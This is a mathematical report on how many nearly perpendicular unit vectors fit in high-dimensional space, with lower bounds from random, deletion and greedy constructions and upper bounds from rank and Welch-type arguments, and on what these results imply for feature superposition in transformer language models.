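# How many almost-orthogonal vectors fit in high-dimensional space, and what this means for superposition in neural networks

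## Angles between vectors, and features as directions

In a space of n dimensions, at most n directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, so a flat sheet has room for two and ordinary space for three. If each pair only has to be within a fixed angle of perpendicular, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with n. Kainen and Kůrková point out in *Quasiorthogonal Dimension* that this result was already implicit in papers from 1955 and 1967 on packing caps onto a sphere. More recently, researchers who study the inner workings of language models have cited it to explain how a model whose internal vectors have a few thousand coordinates could represent far more than a few thousand concepts. How well the result supports that explanation depends on how close to perpendicular the directions must be and on what the network has to do with them.

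### Inner product, cosine and angle

A vector in n dimensions is a list of n numbers, its coordinates. The inner product of two vectors v and w is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates: v·w = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + vₙwₙ. The length of v is the square root of v·v, and a unit vector is a vector of length 1. Dividing any non-zero vector by its length gives a unit vector that points the same way, so unit vectors are enough for studying directions. The inner product of two unit vectors equals the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point opposite ways. For example, the unit vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have inner product 0.6, so the angle between them is about 53°.

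Near a right angle, each change of 0.01 in the cosine changes the angle by a little under 0.6°. A cosine of 0.1 means an angle of about 84.3°, and a cosine of 0.01 means about 89.4°. Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, uses these two values as running examples but warns that neither has any special meaning. If v and w are unit vectors with v·w = 0.1, then v = 0.1w + 0.995u, where u is a unit vector perpendicular to w. (Luisto gives the second coefficient as 0.9, which would make v shorter than 1.) The component along w therefore accounts for only 1% of the squared length of v.

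N is the number of unit vectors in a set. The coherence of the set is the largest absolute cosine between any two of them, and the tolerance, ε, is the largest coherence allowed. At a tolerance of 0.1, the angle between any two vectors must be between 84.3° and 95.7°.

### Limiting one side or both

That definition of tolerance is two-sided because it rules out cosines below −ε as well as above ε. Much of the mathematical literature uses a one-sided condition instead. A spherical code is a set of unit vectors in which every pair is at least an angle θ apart, so every cosine is at most s = cos θ. This condition allows two vectors to point in opposite directions.

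At exactly 90°, the two conditions have different maximums. The two-sided condition allows at most n vectors, because perpendicular non-zero vectors are linearly independent. The one-sided condition allows 2n, which the n vectors of a perpendicular basis and their negatives achieve. To prove that 2n is the maximum, we pick one vector v from a set and subtract from each of the others its component along v. At most one of them, −v, becomes zero. For any two others, u and w, the inner product becomes u·w − (u·v)(w·v). Both u·v and w·v are zero or negative, so their product is at least zero and the inner product does not increase. The remaining vectors therefore form a set of the same kind in n − 1 dimensions. Repeating this removes at most two vectors per dimension, so the original set has at most 2n.

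The doubling works at other angles too. If N vectors satisfy the two-sided condition for some ε below 1, then those vectors and their negatives form a set of 2N vectors that satisfies the one-sided condition with s = ε. So given any upper limit on the size of a spherical code with s = ε, a two-sided set can have at most half that limit.

In low dimensions, allowing angles slightly different from 90° doesn't make room for more vectors. Kainen and Kůrková note that among any three vectors in the plane, some pair must deviate from 90° by at least 30°, which corresponds to a cosine of ±0.5. The lecture chapter *High Dimensional Geometry, Curse of Dimensionality, Dimension Reduction* considers vectors whose pairwise angles are all between 88° and 92°. At most two such vectors fit in the plane and three in ordinary space, the same as at 90°, but in d dimensions the maximum is exp(cd) for some positive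 constant c.

### Why random directions are nearly perpendicular

Let a be a fixed unit vector in n dimensions, and let x be a random one whose coordinates are each +1/√n or −1/√n, decided by independent fair coin tosses. The cosine of the angle between them is the sum of the terms aᵢxᵢ. Each term has mean 0, so the cosine does too. Because the tosses are independent, the variances of the terms add up to (a₁² + … + aₙ²)/n, which is 1/n because a has length 1. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore 1/√n.

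A direction x drawn uniformly from the whole sphere gives the same answer. If we rotate the axes so that a lies along the first one, the cosine is the first coordinate of x. The squares of the n coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each has the same average, so the average squared cosine is 1/n. The widths below come from Luisto's list of language models.

| Dimension n | Typical cosine (1/√n) | Typical deviation from 90° | Where this n occurs |
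|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.577 | 35° | ordinary space |
| 768 | 0.036 | 2.1° | BERT base, GPT-2 small |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.9° | LLaMA-1 7B, Mistral 7B |
| 12,288 | 0.009 | 0.5° | GPT-3 |

This spread is the natural unit for measuring a tolerance. At n = 4,096, a tolerance of 0.1 is 6.4 standard deviations, and hardly any random pair exceeds it. At n = 768, the same tolerance is only 2.8 standard deviations, and roughly one random pair in 180 exceeds it. A tolerance of 0.01 at n = 4,096 is only 0.64 standard deviations, so more than half of all random pairs exceed it.

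A statement about typical pairs is weaker than a statement about every pair in a set, and people have confused the two. Kainen and Kůrková quote a 1986 textbook by the information theorist Richard Hamming, according to which a large n allows almost 2ⁿ almost perpendicular lines. There are 2ⁿ vectors with coordinates ±1, and nearly all pairs of them are close to perpendicular. But two of these vectors that differ in only one sign have a cosine of 1 − 2/n, so they nearly coincide. Kainen and Kůrková suggest that Hamming had the typical pair in mind. In 1992 Robert Hecht-Nielsen and Kůrková conjectured that the count stays exponential even when every pair must be almost perpendicular, and Kainen and Kůrková published a proof for vectors of ±1s the following year. Hecht-Nielsen wanted such vectors to represent the meanings of words.

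### Features in the residual stream

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector for each token from layer to layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector that is the same wherever the token occurs. Every layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its output to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Here n is the number of coordinates in this vector, called the model's width, which ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

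Two of that paper's points concern the geometry. First, rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that acts on it, would not change the model's behaviour, so the individual coordinates have no special meaning and it makes sense to look for directions instead. Second, each feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100n neurons can have written to a stream of n dimensions.

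On the usual account, a model's activation vector represents features, which are properties of the input, such as being a question or being about dogs. The account assumes that each feature has a direction, dᵢ, and a strength on any given input, xᵢ, and that the activations (the vector's values on that input) are the sum x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … over all features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such a representation linear and notes that this isn't a trivial claim. It offers three working definitions of a feature without committing to any. Part of the evidence for directions comes from older work on word vectors, which found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen". Sparse autoencoders are a current tool for finding directions. They are networks trained to approximate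 activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

Feature directions can be nearly perpendicular even when token vectors are not. Luisto measured the cosines between token embeddings in 13 models and found that most are well above zero. In GPT-2 small the average is 0.27, whereas the cosines between random directions would center on 0 with a spread of 0.036. Luisto suggests that most token vectors are mixtures of many underlying directions, and mixtures that share some of those directions will be similar.

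Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, by giving them directions that are not all perpendicular. This causes interference: when one feature is active (non-zero), part of it is included in the measurement of some other feature.

Three features in a plane show both the benefit and the drawback of having more features than dimensions. Their directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.866) and (−0.5, −0.866), spaced 120° apart, so the cosine between any two is −0.5. We read a feature by taking the inner product of the activations with a vector called a probe. Here each feature's probe is its own direction. The last column shows the readings after a ReLU, a standard neural network operation that replaces negative numbers with zero.

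| Features active, each at strength 1 | Activations | Readings for features 1, 2, 3 | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 alone | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.866) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature active at a time, the scheme reads all three features exactly once the ReLU has removed the interference, so two dimensions are enough to represent three features. With two active, it reads each at half its true strength. With all three active, the activations are the same as if none were. Whether a reading is good enough depends on the largest readout error one accepts, written η. An η of 0.1 rules out the second row, where the error is 0.5. Let k be the number of active features on an input, and call an input sparse if k is small. The plane can represent three features accurately only if k is 1.

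The ReLU could remove the interference in the first row because it was negative. If two of the directions had been 60° apart, with a cosine of +0.5, the coherence would have been the same, but the false reading of 0.5 would have survived. The one-sided condition may therefore be more suitable where a network can discard negative readings, and in experiments by Elhage, Hume and their co-authors, small networks did place pairs of features in exactly opposite directions. A purely linear reading keeps negative interference, so it needs the two-sided condition.

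### How the claim entered interpretability

The superposition hypothesis is one explanation for why some neurons in trained networks respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues cite two mathematical results to make it plausible. One is compressed sensing, the recovery of a sparse vector from fewer measurements than it has coordinates. The other is that n dimensions hold only n orthogonal vectors but "exp(n) many" almost orthogonal ones, which they define as having cosine similarity below ε. They give no derivation and refer the reader to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem about mapping a set of points into fewer dimensions while roughly preserving the distances between them.

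The idea was older, as *Toy Models* acknowledges. Several of the same researchers had sketched it that June in *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), and later added a note that the *Toy Models* account supersedes the sketch.

The sentence is mathematically imprecise in two places. It limits the cosine rather than its absolute value, so read literally it states the one-sided condition. It also writes the count as exp(n), leaving out a constant in the exponent that greatly affects the count in practice. For a fixed tolerance ε, the count grows like e to the power rn, apart from factors that grow more slowly. The exponent r, measured in nats per dimension (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms), depends on ε and is far below 1 when ε is small. At n = 4,096, an exponent of 1 would give a number with 1,779 digits, while an exponent of 0.005 gives about 780 million.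 Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call the lemma only "suggestive" on this point, and find that existing theory had not clearly established how much superposition is possible.

The number of almost-orthogonal vectors does not necessarily limit the number of features. The forum post *Alternative Models of Superposition* disputes that assumption, describing a model that was trained only on how well it reconstructed the active features and fitted dozens of them into two dimensions. Garg and colleagues make the related point that accurate linear reading requires a feature's direction to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' probes, but not necessarily to their directions. The two requirements are the same when each feature's direction is also its probe, as in the plane above.

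The number of directions that fit into n dimensions at tolerance ε depends only on geometry. The number a network can use at once also depends on k, on the probes and on η, and it can be very small even when the first number is large. A rough calculation in the forum post *some costs of superposition* assumes that interference from different features adds up like the steps of a random walk. Under that assumption, a layer of n neurons that stores m features can have fewer than n/(8 ln m) of them active at once. The same calculation allows m to be as large as exp(n/8), but with that many features stored, fewer than one can be active at a time.

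## Building exponentially large sets: random choice, deletion and greedy choice

Three short arguments prove that the number of almost-orthogonal unit vectors that fit in n dimensions grows exponentially with n. We can draw vectors at random, draw too many and delete one from each pair that is too far from orthogonal, or add vectors one at a time until no more fit. Each argument gives only a lower bound, so many more vectors may fit.

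The running example is n = 1,000 with a tolerance of ε = 0.2, so the angle between any two vectors must lie between 78.5° and 101.5°. The cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.032, so the tolerance is 6.3 standard deviations.

### Random signs

We draw N random sign vectors by the coin tosses described earlier, so each coordinate is ±1/√n. We call a pair bad if its cosine is above ε or below −ε. The proof below comes from Longest path search's *There are exponentially many vectors with small inner product*, a blog post that responds to the sentence about exp(n) vectors in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The post limits only cosines above ε, and one extra step covers those below −ε.

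We start with a single pair. The product of two independent random signs is itself a random sign, so the cosine is S/n, where S = Z₁ + … + Zₙ and each Zᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The cosine exceeds ε exactly when S exceeds nε. For any positive number λ, that happens exactly when exp(λS) exceeds exp(λnε). By Markov's inequality, the probability that a non-negative quantity exceeds t is at most its average divided by t, so

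P(S > nε) ≤ (average of exp(λS)) / exp(λnε).

Because the tosses are independent, the average of exp(λS) is the nth power of the average of exp(λZ₁), which is (e^λ + e^−λ)/2. The power series of (e^λ + e^−λ)/2 and exp(λ²/2) have terms λ²ʲ/(2j)! and λ²ʲ/(2ʲ j!) respectively, and (2j)! is never smaller than 2ʲ j!, so (e^λ + e^−λ)/2 is at most exp(λ²/2). The probability is therefore at most exp(n(λ²/2 − λε)) for every λ. This bound is smallest at λ = ε, where it equals exp(−nε²/2).

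This is a special case of Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random quantities with a limited range. By symmetry, cosines below −ε are as rare as cosines above ε, so the probability p that a pair is bad is at most 2 exp(−nε²/2).

N vectors form N(N − 1)/2 pairs. The probability that at least one pair is bad is at most the sum of the probabilities for all the pairs (the union bound), which is less than N² exp(−nε²/2). If N is at most exp(nε²/4), the sum is below 1. Some outcome of the coin tosses then has no bad pair, so a set of N vectors within the tolerance exists.

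In the example, the estimate for p is 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ and N can be e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which is 22 times the number of dimensions. If we settle for 2,200 vectors, a single draw fails with probability below 1%.

### Why random choice loses half the exponent

A pair of vectors is bad with probability p of roughly exp(−nε²/2), yet the number of vectors is only exp(nε²/4) because the number of pairs grows like N². To avoid every bad pair, we need N²p to stay near 1, so N can't be much larger than 1/√p, and the square root halves the exponent. The same effect explains the birthday problem, where 23 people are enough to make a shared birthday more likely than not, even with 365 possible birthdays.

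In the example, a million directions drawn uniformly from the sphere are very likely to include a bad pair, so no better proof could make random choice work at that size. The exact value of p is 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, which gives about 86 bad pairs on average. Whether one pair is bad is independent of whether another is, even if the two pairs share a vector, so the variance of the number of bad pairs is no larger than its mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays far from its mean, the probability of having no bad pairs is at most 1/86.

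But 86 bad pairs involve at most 172 of the million vectors. If we delete one vector from each bad pair, about 999,900 vectors remain, and every remaining pair is within the tolerance. Requiring a random draw with no bad pairs therefore limits the size of the set far more than necessary.

In general, if we draw M vectors, the average number of bad pairs is at most M²p/2. Deleting one vector from each bad pair leaves at least M − M²p/2 vectors on average, and some draw does at least as well as the average. This bound is largest at M = 1/p, where half the vectors survive. With Hoeffding's estimate for p, it equals exp(nε²/2)/4, so deletion doubles the exponent we get from random choice alone. In the example, we draw 243 million vectors and keep 121 million.

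### Greedy choice and the covering bound

We can also avoid bad pairs from the start. Under the one-sided condition, where every cosine is at most s = cos θ, we add unit vectors one at a time, each satisfying the condition with all the earlier ones, until no more can be added. Each chosen vector rules out the points at an angle of less than θ from it, which form a spherical cap. When the process stops, the caps cover the whole sphere, because any uncovered point could still join the set. If each cap covers a share σ of the sphere, covering all of it takes at least 1/σ caps, so the set has at least 1/σ vectors.

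Chabauty, Shannon and Wyner each found a form of this argument in the 1950s and 1960s. *On Kissing Numbers and Spherical Codes in High Dimensions* (Jenssen, Joos and Perkins, 2018) calls the result the covering lower bound. Under the two-sided condition, a vector x also rules out the cap around −x, so the guaranteed number halves to 1/(2σ), which does not change the exponent.

To find the exponent, we need σ. The points at an angle x from the center of the cap form a sphere of one dimension fewer with radius sin x, and the size of that sphere is proportional to sinⁿ⁻² x. Adding these up from 0 to θ and dividing by the total for the whole sphere gives

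σ = Γ(n/2) / (√π Γ((n − 1)/2)) × ∫₀^θ sinⁿ⁻² x dx,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that aren't integers. For a fixed θ below 90° and a large n, nearly all of the integral comes from angles just below θ, and the formula approaches

σ ≈ sinⁿ⁻¹ θ / (√(2πn) cos θ).

So 1/σ grows with an exponent of −ln sin θ. Since sin² θ = 1 − s², this equals −½ ln(1 − s²), which is s²/2 + s⁴/4 plus smaller terms. At a small tolerance, this is only slightly larger than the deletion argument's exponent of ε²/2. In the example, the exponents are 0.0204 and 0.0200.

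Using the exact share changes the count more than that comparison suggests. In the example, σ is 8.6 × 10⁻¹¹, while the estimate exp(−nε²/2) is 2.1 × 10⁻⁹, about 24 times as large. Most of the discrepancy comes from the factor √(2πn) cos θ, which is about 16 here and is missing from Hoeffding's inequality. The table below gives the guaranteed sizes under the two-sided condition, first using the estimate and then using σ.

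| Method | Guaranteed size | With the estimate | With the exact share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1/√σ | 22,000 | 108,000 |
| Random choice, then deletion | 1/(4σ) | 121 million | 2.9 billion |
| Greedy choice | 1/(2σ) | 243 million | 5.8 billion |

We can choose greedily without searching the whole sphere by drawing random directions and keeping each one that is compatible with all those already kept. While the set has fewer than 1/(4σ) vectors, the caps around them and their negatives cover less than half the sphere, so each draw succeeds with probability greater than 1/2. Reaching 2.9 billion vectors therefore takes fewer than 6 billion draws on average. Most of the computation is in checking compatibility, which takes several quintillion inner products.

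Under the one-sided condition, greedy choice guarantees 11.6 billion vectors in the example. Longest path search points out that this is an abrupt change from the case where every angle must be a right angle or larger. If every cosine has to be −0.2 or less, at most six vectors fit, however many dimensions there are. To prove this, suppose there are N such vectors. The squared length of their sum is at most N − 0.2N(N − 1), and it can't be negative, so N − 1 is at most 5. In 1,000 dimensions, the maximum is 6 at s = −0.2, 2,000 at s = 0, and at least 11.6 billion at s = 0.2.

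### Quasiorthogonal dimension

Kainen and Kůrková call the two-sided maximum the ε-quasiorthogonal dimension of the space. They state that it is at least exp(nε²/2), which is 485 million in the example, and give a geometric proof and one from graph theory.

The geometric proof is the covering argument. It counts one cap for each vector, although the two-sided condition excludes two. The stated bound still holds in the example, because the two caps together cover 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sphere, well below the 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ that the bound allows.

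The graph-theoretic proof uses only vectors of ±1s. We treat the 2ⁿ sign vectors as the points of a graph and join every bad pair by an edge. Each point has the same number of neighbors, Δ. If we color the points one at a time, never giving neighbors the same color, Δ + 1 colors are enough, since a point's neighbors use at most Δ of them. At least 2ⁿ/(Δ + 1) points therefore share a color, and no two of them form a bad pair. Δ/2ⁿ is essentially the probability that a random pair is bad, so this is the covering bound again, on a finite set of points instead of a sphere.

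Coloring also shows that there are very many exponentially large good sets. By a theorem of Hajnal and Szemerédi, we can color the sign vectors with Δ + 1 colors so that each color occurs almost equally often. For ε = 0.2, Kainen and Kůrková calculate that this divides the vectors into about 2 to the power 0.97n separate sets, each with about 2 to the power 0.03n members. Even so, a random set of the same size will almost certainly contain bad pairs.

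### Better factors, same exponent

For a set of N vectors, Nσ is the average number of caps that contain a random point of the sphere. The covering argument requires this average to be at least 1. Three later papers, all using the one-sided condition, show that it can be much higher.

Jenssen and colleagues raised this factor to cn, where c depends only on the angle θ. They draw a random spherical code from a probability distribution with a parameter λ, where a larger λ favors larger codes. They then pick a random point v, take the cap of angle θ around it, and consider T, the part of the cap at least θ away from every code vector outside it. If T tends to be large, the cap has room for many code vectors, so the average number per cap is high and the code must be large. The code must also be large if T tends to be small, because the cap is then often empty and v could often join the code,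 and the expected size of the code equals λ times the average share of the sphere where another vector could go. Balancing the two cases gives an expected size of at least about cn/σ.

*New lower bounds on kissing numbers and spherical codes in high dimensions* (Gil Fernández, Kim and colleagues, 2021) improved the constant c to a value that simplifies to ½ ln(1 + cos θ). This is 3.44 times the earlier value at 60°, the angle in the kissing problem, which is the problem of finding how many equal balls can touch one ball of the same size. At cos θ = 0.2, c rises from 0.014 to 0.091, a factor of about 6.5.

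Campos, Jenssen and colleagues (2023), in *A New Lower Bound for Sphere Packing*, increased the average again, to about (n ln n)/2. They mainly study packing balls in Euclidean space, but they show that their method also works for spherical codes. The method combines deletion with a kind of greedy choice. They scatter random points far too densely and delete any point that has too many close neighbors or shares too many of them with another point. Then they select a small random batch, remove everything too close to it, and repeat. In a graph of m points with at most Δ neighbors each, ordinary greedy choice finds at least m/(Δ + 1) points with no edges between them. Campos and colleagues prove that a set of about (m ln Δ)/Δ such points exists if no two points have too many neighbors in common.

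With n = 1,000 and cos θ = 0.2, these formulas give improvements over the covering bound by factors of about 14, 91 and 3,450. These numbers are rough, because the theorems hold in the limit of large n and their error terms at n = 1,000 could be substantial. None of the three improvements changes the exponential growth rate. At n = 1,000, a factor of 3,450 adds ln(3,450)/1,000, or about 0.008 nats per dimension. At n = 10,000, the corresponding factor is about 46,000, but it adds only 0.001 nats per dimension, and the contribution continues to shrink toward zero as n grows.

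The exponent is therefore still the one from the original covering argument. Salmon's October 2026 paper on upper bounds, *The Rate of the Delsarte Bound for Binary Codes and Spheres*, lists Shannon's −½ ln(1 − s²) as the achievable rate (0.00503 at s = 0.1 and 0.14384 at s = 0.5). For sign vectors, the greedy bound is called the Gilbert–Varshamov bound, and its exponent (0.0201 in the example) is slightly smaller than the sphere's. *The Honeycomb Framework for Code Bounds* (2026) still uses it as the lower bound, which is exponentially smaller than the best upper bound.

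### What the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma adds

*Toy Models* cites the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma for the exponential count, rather than any of these arguments. Given M points in a space of any dimension and a permitted distortion δ, the lemma guarantees a linear map f into n dimensions that multiplies every squared distance between the points by a factor between 1 − δ and 1 + δ, as long as n is at least some constant times (ln M)/δ². A statement about almost-orthogonal vectors follows from the lemma in a few steps, although Longest path search doubts that the lemma translates into one in any obvious way.

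In a space of N dimensions, we take the N vectors of a perpendicular basis, e₁ to e_N, each of length 1, together with the origin. Every basis vector is at squared distance 1 from the origin and 2 from every other basis vector. The lemma supplies a map f that nearly preserves these distances. Since f is linear, it sends the origin to itself, so the squared length of each f(eᵢ) is between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. The squared distance between any two images is between 2 − 2δ and 2 + 2δ. For any two vectors u and w,

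2 u·w = |u|² + |w|² − |u − w|².

If u and w are the images of two basis vectors, the right-hand side is between −4δ and 4δ, so their inner product is at most 2δ in absolute value. Dividing by their lengths gives a cosine of at most 2δ/(1 − δ) in absolute value. Setting δ = ε/(2 + ε) makes this bound equal to the tolerance ε, so the N images are almost-orthogonal directions in n dimensions. The origin must be among the points because shifting all the images by the same vector would change the angles between them but not the distances.

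For a fixed ε, this allows N to grow exponentially with n, so the citation is sound, but the rate is much lower than the direct arguments give. Kainen and Kůrková quote a version of the lemma by Dasgupta and Gupta, in which n ≥ 4 ln M/(δ²/2 − δ³/3) is enough. For a small tolerance, this gives an exponent of about ε²/32, which is an eighth of the exponent for random signs and a sixteenth of the exponent for deletion or greedy choice.

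In the example, δ is 1/11, and 1,000 dimensions are enough for only 2.6 points. One of those has to be the origin, so the lemma guarantees a single vector, whereas a perpendicular basis has 1,000. This version of the lemma would require about 10,300 dimensions to guarantee the 22,000 vectors that random signs provide in 1,000.

The weakness comes from bounding inner products through distances. A standard proof of the lemma takes f to be a random matrix, which maps each basis vector to one of its columns. If the entries of the matrix are random signs divided by √n, its columns are exactly the random sign vectors from the first proof above. Garg and colleagues use random columns with normally distributed entries as their feature directions. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the inner products of the columns directly, whereas the lemma bounds the distortion of squared distances, which must be at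 most about ε/2 to keep the cosines within ε.

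## Upper bounds from rank: why a very small tolerance buys almost nothing

In 1,000 dimensions at a tolerance of 0.02, greedy choice guarantees fewer than two directions, while a perpendicular basis has 1,000. Linear algebra strictly limits how far the count can exceed the number of dimensions at small tolerances. At 0.02, at most 1,666 directions fit. The same argument, applied to powers of the cosines, limits the count at every tolerance below 1.

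### The table of inner products

The Gram matrix G of N unit vectors in n dimensions is the N × N table of their inner products, with vᵢ·vⱼ in row i and column j. Its diagonal entries are 1, and all the others lie between −ε and ε.

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of linearly independent rows it contains. Every row of G is a combination of the same n lists (the first coordinates of all N vectors, their second coordinates, and so on), so the rank of G is at most n. If the vectors were all perpendicular, G would have 0s everywhere off the diagonal, and its rank would be N. The question is therefore how close a matrix of rank at most n can come to an identity matrix with many more than n rows.

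For any symmetric table of rank r,

(sum of the diagonal entries)² ≤ r × (sum of the squares of all entries).

To prove this, we use the eigenvalues of the table, which are the factors by which it stretches certain perpendicular directions. Exactly r of them are non-zero. They add up to the sum of the diagonal entries (the trace), and their squares add up to the sum of the squares of all entries. If r numbers have a fixed sum, their squares add up to at least the square of that sum divided by r, with equality when the numbers are all equal.

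In G, the diagonal adds up to N. The squares add up to at most N + N(N − 1)ε². The inequality becomes N² ≤ n(N + N(N − 1)ε²), and dividing by N and collecting terms gives N(1 − nε²) ≤ n(1 − ε²). If ε is below 1/√n, we can divide again:

N ≤ n(1 − ε²)/(1 − nε²).

Noga Alon's *Perturbed identity matrices have high rank* (2009) treats the rank inequality as well known and derives several results from it, including a convenient form of this bound. If ε is 1/(w√n) for some w above 1, then N is less than n·w²/(w² − 1). The cosine between random directions has standard deviation 1/√n, so a tolerance of 0.7 standard deviations allows fewer than 2n vectors, and a tolerance of 0.1 allows at most about 1% more than n.

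### The Welch bound

Solving the same inequality for the tolerance gives

ε² ≥ (N − n)/(n(N − 1)).

This is the Welch bound, which Lloyd Welch published in 1974 for designing communication signals that interfere little with one another. The proof uses only the sum of the squares, so the right-hand side is also a lower bound on the average squared cosine over all pairs. When N is much larger than n, that bound is close to 1/n, which is the average for random directions. A carefully chosen set of a million directions in 1,000 dimensions can therefore avoid the largest cosines found in a random set, but its average squared cosine can't be noticeably lower.

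A set meets the Welch bound exactly when all the non-zero eigenvalues of G are equal and all the cosines have the same absolute value. Three directions spaced 120° apart in the plane meet it, since the formula gives N ≤ 3 for n = 2 and ε = 0.5. So do the six long diagonals of an icosahedron in three dimensions, where every cosine is ±1/√5 and the formula gives N ≤ 6.

The bound also applies to every subset of a larger set. Among any 1,667 vectors in 1,000 dimensions, at least one pair must have an absolute cosine above 0.02, so an exponentially large set contains a great many such pairs. *On the structure of low-rank matrices that approximate the identity matrix* (2024) describes this argument as one way to estimate how many large entries such a table must have.

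### One degree in a hundred dimensions

Suppose the angle between every pair of vectors must be between 89° and 91° in 100 dimensions. The tolerance ε is cos 89° = 0.01745, so nε² is 0.0305, and the bound is 100 × 0.9997/0.9695 = 103.1. At most 103 vectors fit, three more than at exactly 90°.

Even that is slightly too high, because the maximum is 102. Three groups of 34 vectors reach it if the cosine is −1/67 within a group and 1/67 between groups. The three groups then have the same sum, because the squared distance between any two group sums is 68 − 68 × (33 + 34)/67 = 0. Two of the 102 vectors are therefore combinations of the others, so the whole set fits into 100 dimensions. Since 1/67 is about 0.0149, every angle is within 0.86° of perpendicular.

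To see why a 103rd vector doesn't fit, note that 103 vectors in 100 dimensions satisfy at least three independent linear relations. Let P be the 103-by-103 matrix that projects onto three dimensions' worth of these relations. Then the product GP is zero, and so is its trace. The diagonal entries of P add up to 3, so the off-diagonal terms have to cancel that 3:

3 ≤ ε × (sum of the absolute off-diagonal entries of P).

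Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the sum on the right gives the Welch bound again. *Nearly orthogonal vectors and small antipodal spherical codes* (Bukh and Cox, 2018) gives a tighter limit for sets of n + k vectors when k is small. This limit depends on sets of k(k + 1)/2 lines in k dimensions that meet at equal angles. Such sets exist for k = 1, 2, 3, 7 and 23, and in those cases Bukh and Cox could determine the smallest possible coherence. For k = 3 the lines are the icosahedron's diagonals, and the sum is at most (1 + √5)N/2 − 3, which is 163.7 for N = 103. The coherence must then be at least 0.0183, which is more than the 0.01745 allowed.

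This refinement matters only when the number of vectors is slightly above n. According to *Game of Sloanes* (2019), a catalog of the best known arrangements in complex space, the Bukh–Cox bound is the strongest only up to about n plus a multiple of √n vectors. Beyond that, Welch-type bounds are stronger.

The argument with P doesn't use the symmetry of G, so it also applies to a table of readings in which each feature's probe differs from the feature's direction. The Welch bound therefore still holds with separate probes, as long as each probe reads its own feature at full strength and every other feature at no more than ε.

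### Limiting only positive cosines

Under the one-sided condition the rank inequality alone is not enough, because negative cosines can be as large as −1 and can make the sum of squares large. Balla (2023), in *Small codes*, showed how to control them. We fix one vector u, and for every vector v whose cosine with u is negative, we write x_v for its absolute value. The vector u + Σ x_v v has a squared length of at least zero. Multiplying out, and using the fact that no cosine is above ε, we get

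Σ x_v² ≤ 1 + ε(Σ x_v)².

At ε = 0, the squares of the negative cosines in each row of G add up to at most 1. With the diagonal entry, each row contributes at most 2 to the sum of squared entries, so N² ≤ n × 2N and N ≤ 2n, the maximum given at the start of the report. For positive ε, Balla also bounds the sums Σ x_v and concludes that 2n + k vectors must have a coherence (counting only positive cosines) of at least ((8k/27 + 1)^(1/3) − 1)/(2n + k).

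In 1,000 dimensions with a limit of 0.001, this allows at most 2,096 vectors, compared with 1,001 under the two-sided condition. In general, the count stays close to 2n as long as the limit is much smaller than n^(−2/3). Balla points out that this power of n is the best possible, because a 1971 construction by Sidelnikov gives on the order of n^(4/3) vectors with ±1 entries when the limit is a constant times n^(−2/3). At that limit, the two-sided condition still allows only slightly more than n vectors. A reader that can discard negative interference therefore gains much more than a factor of two, but the number of vectors still doesn't grow exponentially with n.

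### Raising every cosine to a power

Once ε reaches 1/√n, the denominator 1 − nε² is zero or negative and the inequality no longer limits N. We can still get a bound by first making the off-diagonal entries of G smaller. Raising every entry to the power t keeps the diagonal entries at 1 and shrinks the others to at most εᵗ in absolute value. This also increases the rank, but by a limited amount.

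In the plane with t = 2, for instance, the square of v·w is

(v₁w₁ + v₂w₂)² = v₁²w₁² + 2v₁v₂w₁w₂ + v₂²w₂².

This is the inner product of (v₁², √2 v₁v₂, v₂²) with the corresponding vector for w. The squared table is the Gram matrix of vectors in three dimensions, so its rank is at most 3. In n dimensions, the vectors for the t-th power have one coordinate for each way of choosing t of the n original coordinates with repetition allowed, which gives D = C(n + t − 1, t) coordinates. These longer vectors are the t-th tensor powers of the original ones. The step works only for whole-number powers. For example, Alon gives tables of rank 2, of any size, that have full rank after we take the square root of every entry.

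The rank inequality now applies with D in place of n and εᵗ in place of ε. Whenever Dε²ᵗ is below 1,

N ≤ D(1 − ε²ᵗ)/(1 − Dε²ᵗ).

Raising t by one multiplies D by (n + t)/(t + 1) and ε²ᵗ by ε². The product Dε²ᵗ may grow at first, but it shrinks once t exceeds roughly nε². For small tolerances, it falls below 1 when t is around e·nε², where e ≈ 2.718. Raising t more than necessary makes D larger and the bound weaker. The table gives the best bound for n = 1,000.

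| Tolerance ε | In units of 1/√n | Best power t | Upper bound on N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.02 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.03 | 1 | 1,001 |
| 0.01 | 0.32 | 1 | 1,111 |
| 0.02 | 0.63 | 1 | 1,666 |
| 0.03 | 0.95 | 1 | 9,991 |
| 0.035 | 1.11 | 2 | 2.0 million |
| 0.05 | 1.58 | 5 | 4.7 × 10¹³ |
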